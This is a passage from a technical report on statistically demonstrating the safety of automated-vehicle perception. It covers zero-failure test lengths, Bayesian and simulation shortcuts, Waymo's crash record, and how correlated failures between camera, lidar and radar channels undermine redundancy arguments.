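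In the example at the start of this section, the highest threshold produces a false alarm in 0.135% of clear minutes. If errors in clear light are unrelated to the detector's score, the detector will flag about one in 740 of them, by chance. A perfect visibility detector would flag none, because it would never raise an alarm in clear light. More training images of fog and glare would therefore not help the detector catch these errors.

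The limit matters more as the detector gets better. The earlier network finds 99.5% of pedestrians in clear light and 80% in glare, with 5% of pedestrians in glare. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, it misses about 48 in clear light and 100 in glare. If a detector recognises 90% of the glare in time, only 10 of the misses in glare remain without a warning. The 48 misses in clear light also remain, and now make up more than 80% of the misses without a warning. Improving the detector from 90% to 99% would remove only nine of the remaining 58.

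Monitors for unfamiliar inputs can catch some of the 48 cases, if something about the pedestrian or the scene is unusual. Consistency checks can catch those where the network detects the pedestrian in some images and misses them in others. Neither method catches steady errors on scenes that look ordinary to both the monitor and a person, such as when the network classifies an occupied lane as empty with high confidence in image after image. To detect such an error while driving, the car needs another source of information about that lane, such as a lidar echo, and that source must not fail for the same reason.

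## How much driving it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

Errors that no onboard monitor catches still count towards the failure rate, which a developer can measure by driving the car and counting its failures. But a good system rarely fails, so a test without failures has to be very long before it is good evidence that the failure rate is low.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it completes a test without failing is:

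chance of no failures = exp(−failure rate × exposure)

Exposure is the number of hours or miles driven. The tester chooses a small probability, alpha, and makes the test long enough that a system exactly at the permitted failure rate would pass no more often than that. Solving for exposure gives the zero-failure rule:

exposure ≥ −ln(alpha) / permitted failure rate

If alpha is 5%, −ln(alpha) is about 3, so the system has to run for three times the permitted mean time between failures without a single one. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule from the chance of a fatal accident per kilometre. Applied to failure rates from the earlier examples, with a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, it gives:

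| Permitted failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours (lane keeping, driver assistance) | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| One in 200,000 hours (missing the car ahead, ADS) | 600,000 | 2 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 820 years |

Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a system failing at or above the permitted rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough.

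The rule also applies to deaths per mile. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in the first half of 2026. An ADS would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

### When the system fails during the test

A system can be good enough and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing the zero-failure test. The developer can improve its chances by allowing some failures and driving for longer. If the test allows k failures, the exposure has to satisfy:

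exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + xᵏ/k!) ≤ alpha, where x = permitted rate × exposure

For one failure this becomes exp(−x) × (1 + x) ≤ 0.05, which gives x = 4.7. One allowed failure therefore raises the requirement from 3 to 4.7 divided by the permitted rate. For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour:

| Failures allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a system twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 22% |
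| 1 | 47 million | 31% |
| 3 | 78 million | 46% |
| 10 | 170 million | 77% |

The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn that extending a test after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer plans for 30 million hours without a failure but, if one occurs, extends the test to 47 million hours. A system exactly at the permitted rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

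### The braking example in ISO 21448

Annex C of ISO 21448 applies this reasoning to automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. The hazard is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation in symbols.

The developer first needs a benchmark, which in this case is how far people drive between rear-end collisions:

benchmark distance = total distance driven per year / rear-end collisions per year

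To be cautious, the developer uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the number of collisions. A safety factor greater than 1 makes the requirement stricter than the benchmark. Another factor, below 1, corrects for collisions in the statistics that happened because a human driver braked for a good reason. The result is the permitted rate of unintended braking. The developer then assumes that unintended braking events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate, and applies the zero-failure rule.

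Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million kilometres. If we ignore the correction for justified braking, a safety factor of 2 allows one unintended braking every 4 million kilometres. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, the cars have to drive 12 million kilometres without any unintended braking. A hundred test cars that each cover 500 kilometres a day would need eight months.

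The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67%, and raising it to 99% would multiply the distance by 4.6. That factor fits a starting confidence of 63%, which a developer reaches by driving the permitted mean distance between failures once without a failure. A system exactly at the limit would pass that test 37% of the time.

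The benchmark is conservative in one respect, because most unintended braking doesn't cause a collision. But it assumes the function could prevent every rear-end collision, which it can't.

For an ADS, the same method gives test distances that are too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a level 3 ADS needs about as much road testing as current level 2 driver assistance. That amount of testing may be feasible, but it would not demonstrate the much lower failure rate that an unsupervised system needs.

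### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance:

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Allow for hazardous events that cause no harm | The estimated share that causes harm is right for this system |
| Measure how often a trigger occurs and how often it leads to failure, then multiply | Both figures apply to the system under test |
| Test redundant channels separately | The channels don't fail for the same reasons |
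| Accept less confidence or a smaller safety factor | The developer can justify the extra uncertainty |
| Check the results continuously and stop when they are clear enough | Both failure rates that the test compares are at least as strict as the requirement |
| Use knowledge from before the test | That knowledge is sound and still applies |
| Drive on difficult routes | The developer knows how much more often they cause failures, and why |
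| Estimate rare crashes from near misses | Near misses and crashes follow the same statistical pattern |
| Convert old recordings for new sensors | The converted data matches what the new sensors would record |
| Test a catalogue of scenarios | The catalogue covers what matters, and behaviour changes smoothly between tested cases |

The first method can reduce the required driving the most for the least effort. In the braking example, if one unintended braking in 50 causes a rear-end collision, the permitted braking rate is 50 times higher and the required distance falls from 12 million to 240,000 kilometres. But the one-in-50 figure must itself be estimated, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the required distance.

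None of the ten methods was both fully worked out and widely accepted, and none could fully replace road testing. Betschinske and colleagues found almost no detailed examples of such a calculation, apart from a few estimates of distance. They describe their ratings of the methods as subjective.

### How the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, that the system doesn't change, that the test roads resemble those the car will use later, and that the tester notices every failure. An automated car breaks all of these assumptions to some degree.

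Software updates are the most obvious problem. If a company changes its perception network every month, a fleet of 1,000 cars collects about 300,000 hours with each version. Without a failure, those hours support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁷. Even after eight years of driving, the company would not have 30 million hours with any one version. It may have good reason to think that each new version is at least as safe as the last, but the rule doesn't take that into account.

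A system's average failure rate can change when it moves to a new city, because the mix of driving conditions changes. Suppose a system fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour on dry roads and 10⁻⁵ per hour in snow. If it moves from a city without snow to one where it snows in 10% of driving hours, its average failure rate rises about elevenfold.

Failures can also cluster. If a fleet meets the same unusual lane closure 300 times, the cars may all handle it or all fail, because they run the same software. Those 300 encounters provide much less evidence about other closures than 300 encounters at different sites would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence by adding another unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run did.

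Whether a tester notices every failure depends on what counts as a failure. Crashes are rare and hard to overlook, while perception errors are more common but can only be found with labelled recordings. If reviewers find only half of the errors, a record in which they found none supports a failure rate twice as high as the one the rule gives.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to check perception this way in Germany. They started from 250 million kilometres of human driving per fatal accident and assumed one labelled image every 10 metres. They then multiplied by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 because the public would expect an automated car to be safer, and by 2 because perception may use only half of the permitted risk. The result was 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, their low estimate of the labelling cost was about 1.16 trillion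 euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

They also considered labelling only the images with a road user who matters for safety, but rejected this because past fatal accidents with driver assistance had begun in situations that a person would not have considered critical. Leaving out images of such situations would exclude many of the failures that have no visible cause.

Using another network to label the images would be much cheaper, but a pedestrian whom both networks miss would count as a correct result. Human annotators also make mistakes. If they miss one pedestrian in 1,000, someone has to check every disagreement between them and the network before the test can measure a miss rate of one in 100,000. That check would still not find pedestrians whom both the annotators and the network missed.

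Sometimes a recording can't show what the correct decision was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes. Later events usually show whether it was right to let the car continue. If the monitor brakes, however, the recording doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so the tester has to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong.

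Their paper also examines records that count failures without giving their type. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. They show that an assessor who sees only "four failures" can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious about the missing detail. Their calculation does not include labeling errors, which could make real records even less reliable.

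### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule doesn't account for anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics does, by starting with a probability that the system is safe and updating it as results come in. This normally requires assigning a starting probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify those probabilities in detail, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on them.

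*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then takes the least favourable answer given by any prior probability distribution that fits this belief.

In their example, human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the design goal is one hundredth of that rate. The assessor is 90% confident that the ADS meets the goal and wants to be 95% confident that it is no worse than a human driver. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human. After a test without deaths, the odds become:

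new odds = old odds × (chance that the good car has no deaths / chance that the bad car has no deaths)

The odds that the car meets the goal start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so driving without a death has to multiply them by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. Over that distance, the good car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the bad car has a 47% chance. The ordinary zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles for the same limit. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, the method requires 476 million miles.

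Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial belief. A car slightly worse than a human driver would pass the 69-million-mile test almost half the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety monitor without machine learning, which engineers can check with conventional methods. That figure would be much harder to justify for a perception network, or for a monitor that relies on the network's object list.

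Betschinske and colleagues are also doubtful, noting that no standard method exists for turning expert knowledge into a starting probability. They recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely until there is one.

If a death occurs during the test, strong initial confidence in the car can increase the number of miles needed. To show that the rate is below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, conservative Bayesian inference with 90% initial confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, while the rule for one failure needs 1.15 billion. The Bayesian figure is higher because its least favourable case assumes that a good car would be almost perfect, which makes a death strong evidence that the car is not good.

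The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the original version needed. This is because the assessor also had a 90% belief that the original met the design goal, but for the new version has only a belief about how it compares with the old one.

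*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The system stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

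### Simulation and deliberately difficult tests

Another way to save driving is to include more of the cases in which the system is likely to fail. A simulator can produce glare every few seconds, for example. The failure rate in such a test is too high to represent ordinary driving, so the tester gives each run a weight:

weight = how common the case is on the road / how common it is in the test

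estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

This is called importance sampling. Suppose glare is present in 5% of real encounters with pedestrians, but in half of 10,000 simulated encounters. The system fails in 100 of the 5,000 simulated encounters in glare and 5 of the 5,000 in clear light. A failure in glare has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and one in clear light has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9) / 10,000, or about 0.2%. Without the weights, it would be over 1%.

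About half of that estimate comes from five failures in clear light. By chance there could easily have been two or ten, so that part of the estimate is very uncertain. Adding more glare to the test would increase the uncertainty, because fewer runs would be left for clear light. The method works best when the tester already knows where the failures are.

Reweighting simulated runs doesn't work for a case that nobody included in the simulation. The case's weight would be its share of real driving divided by its share of simulated runs, which is zero, and there would be no run to apply the weight to. Suppose an overturned truck appears in one real encounter in 100,000 and the system always fails to detect it. The trucks add 10⁻⁵ to the true failure rate but nothing to the estimate. Running the simulation a million more times would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

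A tester can look for missing cases by recording ordinary traffic, but this takes as long as the zero-failure rule implies. For a 95% chance of recording a case that occurs once in a million hours, the cars need to drive three million hours. Someone then has to recognise that the case matters, which is especially hard if it looks ordinary to a person.

Even in the cases simulators include, Betschinske and colleagues also consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road tests completely. Developers can avoid some of this inaccuracy by replaying real recordings through new software. But a new camera, or the same camera in a different position, would produce different images from those recorded. Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

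### The largest road record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
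| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. These differences are far too large to be chance.

IIHS had published its own comparison, covering 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, in July 2026, two months before Waymo released these figures. IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

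The human benchmark has some weaknesses. It excludes freeways, contains almost no snow, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and includes drunk drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. That matters if the question is whether Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car, but less if it is whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries.

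Even this record is too short to show much about deaths. Demonstrating the current US rate takes 294 million miles without a death, and Waymo's record includes one in September 2025. According to the local news report *Data* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was then hit by another car. With one death, the requirement rises to 465 million miles. At its current pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would meet that requirement in about a year if nobody else dies in a crash with one of its cars.

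The record supports a stronger claim about serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than the benchmark, which leaves about three. The formula for three failures gives at least 35 million miles between serious crashes at 95% confidence, or 1.75 million hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. Serious crashes caused by perception are at least that rare, because they are a subset of all serious crashes.

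This limit is an average over several years of software, so it may not hold for the current version. It could also be too favourable, because Waymo classes a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. And it covers only errors that led to a serious crash. If one in five relevant perception errors leads to a serious crash, as in the earlier example, the record would be consistent with one relevant error every 350,000 hours. If only one in 100 does, it would be consistent with one every 17,500 hours.

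Someone would have to find out what caused each crash to learn more about perception. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. If another driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash raises Waymo's rate but isn't evidence about its perception.

Other cases are harder to assign. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but passing cars then blocked its view of the officer. It drove on and hit another vehicle. Perception had recognised the signal, so the failure may have been in how the system retained it or in what the planner did once the officer was out of sight.

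A crash rate also misses errors that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo reported 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision or injury, but incidents like these led to the freeway ban in California.

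## Redundant sensors and failures they share

By the zero-failure rule, showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a failure. Redundancy offers a shortcut. Suppose a car has one perception channel that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, and either of them can detect a pedestrian alone. The car then misses the pedestrian only if both channels fail at once. If they fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply:

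chance that both fail = chance that the camera channel fails × chance that the radar-lidar channel fails

If their failures were independent, two channels that each fail in one encounter in 10,000 would fail together in one in 100 million. Showing the joint rate directly takes 300 million encounters without a joint failure, while showing each channel's rate takes only 30,000 encounters without a failure of that channel.

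Weast applies the same argument to driving time. If each channel goes 10⁴ hours between safety-relevant failures, the pair goes 10⁸ hours, ten times the target of 10⁷. A hundred cars could test a channel in a few months. The 10⁸ figure counts two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same hour, which is stricter than necessary. If each failure lasts one second, independent channels would fail at the same moment about once in 180 billion hours. That figure is not credible, because it depends entirely on the channels being independent.

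### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye designed its ADS around this argument. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Each set of sensors, or channel, builds a complete model of the car's surroundings. The production car relies mainly on the camera channel, with the radar-lidar channel as a backup. Mobileye also uses the camera channel in SuperVision, a driver-assistance system.

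The usual alternative is to fuse the data from all sensors into one picture, as Waymo's encoder does. A fused network can combine a faint image with a few lidar points, neither of which would be enough alone. But the car then depends on one picture, and a developer can test the network only as a whole. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that each software update of a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data, compared with tens of thousands for a separate channel.

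Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment. The comparison is fair for software bugs, but a shared cause, such as falling into water together, can disable both phones at once.

Sensors may also overlap only in part. Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so it cannot check a camera that misreads the colour. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) call this incomplete redundancy in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*. They also note that sensor performance changes with the surroundings.

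### One shared failure in a hundred

Suppose each channel fails in 10⁻⁴ of encounters, and in 1% of those failures the other channel fails for the same reason. The chance that both fail is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, not 10⁻⁸. Sharing one failure in a hundred makes the pair a hundred times worse. Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula for two channels with the same small failure probability p:

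chance that both fail ≈ correlation × p + p²

For rare failures, the correlation is roughly the share of one channel's failures that also occur in the other. If that share stays the same, halving p in both channels only halves the joint probability of failure, whereas it would cut it to a quarter if the channels were independent.

Shared failures can have many causes. A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) mentions gusts of rain and objects that reflect little. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other, which could make two channels place the same pedestrian in different spots. The networks may also share a gap in their training data, such as no examples of people carrying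 plywood.

### Easy and hard encounters

Channels can fail together even without a common fault. In this example, the channels are independent within each kind of encounter:

| Encounters | Share | Each channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard | 1% | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| All | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The true probability that both channels fail is about 83 times the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ that a developer would get by multiplying their average failure rates. The lidar channel's chance of failing is 0.11% overall, but 9% when the camera channel has failed. A camera failure is a sign that the encounter is probably hard, though it doesn't cause the lidar failure here.

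A developer who knows which encounters are hard can group them by difficulty, multiply the sensors' failure rates within each group, and weight the results by how common each group is to find how often the sensors fail together. This doesn't work if encounters are hard for a reason nobody has recorded.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs. They imagined a population of programmers working separately from the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programmers whose program fails on it. For two programs chosen at random:

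chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Even if the programmers worked separately, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because otherwise the variance is greater than zero. In the example above, the variance accounts for nearly all of the joint probability.

Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programmers wrote versions of the same program. Each version went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs.

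Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions deliberately built by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that such forced diversity can in theory do better than independence. Suppose the 1% of encounters that are hard for the camera channel are easy for the radar-lidar channel, and vice versa. The probability that both channels fail then falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of the product of their average failure probabilities. This is a strong argument for combining physically different sensors, since darkness is hard for a camera but not for lidar. The benefit is smaller in fog, which scatters laser light too.

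Testing can reduce the diversity between redundant channels. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of the software more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If engineers debug both channels on the same recordings, the remaining failures will tend to occur in situations missing from those recordings, and both channels may share them.

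Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye allow for some dependence between subsystems. They assume that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, so if each fails with probability p, a majority vote of three fails with a probability of at most 3cp². The shortcut works if c is close to 1, but in the example with easy and hard encounters, c is 83.

### What correlation does to the test

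Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that a direct test of perception would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent networks would reduce this to 52.2 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the networks would raise it to 36.9 billion.

Berk and colleagues found a similar effect for three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for the group. If the sensors are independent, each may make an error every 20 hours, and 40 hours of testing are enough. At a correlation of 10⁻⁴, the test takes up to 5,900 hours. If the sensors always fail together, it takes 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor. (Their Bayesian method makes this lower than the 30 million hours of the zero-failure rule.)

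Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of real networks. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of animals and machines. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs, while using different network designs had almost no effect.

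The researchers also trained networks to avoid each other's errors, which brought the correlation for letters below 0.3 but reduced accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view worked better. Five networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, if two channels each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, a joint failure is only four times rarer than a failure of one given channel, instead of 10,000 times rarer if the failures were independent.

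Errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were confident. The correlation was close to 1 in the eighth of the images on which the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident eighth. Some of the confident errors may come from mislabeled images, which would count as failures for both networks. But if the pattern holds for driving, a second network of the same kind would be least useful against errors that a confidence monitor also misses.

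These were toy tasks, and camera and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do. A developer could reasonably hope for a much lower correlation, but proving it is about as hard as the original test. To show that the channels share fewer than one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 failures of one channel with none shared by the other. If a channel fails once in 10,000 encounters, that takes 300 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formal test of correlation.

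### Cameras and lidar on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide a measurement on real traffic. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same public recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The columns for independent misses and for each sensor's total misses follow from their counts:

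| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both detectors missed the same object about one and a half times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Distance explains part of this excess because far objects are hard for both, though *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects camera detectors more than lidar detectors. But the excess remains within every distance band, so the two sensors must share other difficulties, probably including partly hidden objects.

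The factor could not have exceeded 1.9 here even if the camera had missed everything that lidar missed, so one and a half is substantial. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is about 0.40. If two channels, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, had the same correlation, they would fail together about 4,000 times as often as independent ones. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay that high for such rare failures.

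The miss rates are weak evidence of how commercial systems perform. The detectors were research models, many of the objects were distant, and a detection counted only if its box overlapped the object's true box well enough. The analysis also leaves out weather and light, the conditions in which cameras and lidar should differ most.

In the same data, the camera detector found 46.4% of the objects, and at least one of the camera and lidar detectors found 68.8%. Lidar alone found 20.8% of pedestrians, and the camera alone found another 13.7%. The camera was particularly useful for small objects such as traffic cones, but it rarely found trucks that lidar missed.

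Cao and colleagues also report that, on a standard detection score out of 100, the camera detector got 55.0 and the lidar detector 65.5. Merging their finished detections gave 66.7, while four networks that combined the sensor data earlier scored between 67.3 and 72.1. Keeping the channels separate therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, and a developer has to weigh that loss against the easier safety argument.

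### Error rates without labels

Labelling is a large part of the cost of these tests. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on validating perception, describes a way to estimate error rates without labels. The car records which sensors report an object in a given area at each moment. A statistical model treats whether a real object is present as unknown, and estimates the detection and false alarm rates that best explain how often each combination of reports occurs. A fleet of customer cars could supply the data, covering far more situations than a test fleet can.

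The method works because disagreements between sensors reveal their errors. Suppose two sensors never report objects that aren't there. Each detects 900 objects, and 810 of those are the same objects. The second sensor found 90% of what the first one found, so its detection rate should be about 90%, and the same is true of the first sensor. The estimated number of real objects is therefore 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, of which both sensors missed ten.

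If there are also 100 objects that neither sensor can detect, such as people in very dark clothing, the records stay the same. The method still estimates a detection rate of 90% and ten joint misses, but the true rate is 900 out of 1,100, or 82%, and there are 110 joint misses.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their model can include dependence between sensors, but it gives the right error rates only if it describes that dependence adequately. Its results come from a numerical experiment in which the researchers knew the truth. On the road, someone would have to find joint misses another way, such as with a better reference sensor or human labels.

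### When the channels disagree

If the camera channel reports a pedestrian and the radar-lidar channel reports an empty road, the car needs a rule for whether to brake. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a ghost in 0.1% of empty scenes, and all errors are independent:

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | Ghosts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel reports an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% |
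| Either of two channels does | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two channels do | 2% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three channels do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Braking when either channel raises an alarm nearly eliminates missed obstacles but doubles false braking, and requiring both alarms does the opposite. If one in ten of each channel's misses is shared with the other, braking on either alarm still misses about 0.1% of obstacles, ten times as many as in the table.

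The "either" rule also limits how much testing a developer can save, because the channels' miss probabilities multiply but their false-braking rates add. If the car may brake dangerously for an object that isn't there at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, each channel gets half that allowance, and the zero-failure rule requires 60 million hours of testing for each. A few tens of thousands of hours per channel are therefore enough to test for misses but not for false braking. Weast avoids this problem only by assuming that false alarms cause no crashes.

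A two-out-of-three vote reduces both misses and false alarms. In an example from Berk and colleagues' 2018 paper, the limit is 10⁻⁹ of each per hour. If the three sensors are independent, each may make about 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors of either kind per hour, and testing for that rate takes on the order of 1,000 hours. But each sensor has to be good enough to find obstacles alone, and one of them may not be at night or with dirt on a lens. Berk and colleagues suggest restricting when the car drives, adding lighting and cleaning, or redoing the calculation with two sensors for part of the time.

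A majority vote can fail more often than a single channel. If each channel has a 60% chance of failing in an encounter, a majority vote of three independent channels fails 65% of the time.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla justifies using only cameras by pointing out that people drive by sight, on roads whose signs, markings and signals are designed for eyes. If a person can drive safely with two eyes, a car with cameras all around should have enough information, and the remaining problem is to interpret it. With only cameras, the car also never has to decide between a camera and a radar that disagree.

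Some evidence supports this. Mobileye says it has built a development car that can drive on cameras alone, although its ADS design adds radar and lidar. Camera detectors are also improving. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, a camera design from 2021 scored 29.8 and one from 2023 scored 55.0, although the lidar detector still scored higher.

Cheap sensors also make a large fleet affordable, and its failure rate could be measured directly instead of calculated by assuming that sensors fail independently. If the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's investigation of FSD each used the system for ten hours, they would accumulate 32 million hours, more than the 30 million needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The result would be convincing only if all the cars ran the same software and Tesla recorded every relevant failure, including those that a driver corrected.

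Relying on cameras alone is harder to justify for an ADS than for driver assistance. With FSD (Supervised), the driver is a second channel. In fog or low sun, the driver and the cameras have trouble at the same time, as in the crashes NHTSA is investigating. In clear light, though, an attentive driver could catch many errors the cameras make for no visible reason. An ADS has no driver as a backup, and more cameras or a second camera network probably wouldn't fill that role, because they would be affected by the same glare and make many of the same learned mistakes.

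Lidar and radar should share fewer failures with a camera than a second camera would. Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's road records can't isolate this benefit, because the companies also differ in their maps, software, operating areas and use of human supervision. Cao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by testing camera and lidar detectors on the same objects at the same moment. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, and both detectors missed 31.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 21.3%.

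## What approval rules and safety standards ask for

Countries differ in who judges whether a car's perception is good enough. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can buy a car afterwards and test it. In Europe and Japan, a government authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The rules also differ in the evidence they require. Some prescribe a test, one has the manufacturer declare the range of its sensors, and the newest require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

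### Emergency braking tests

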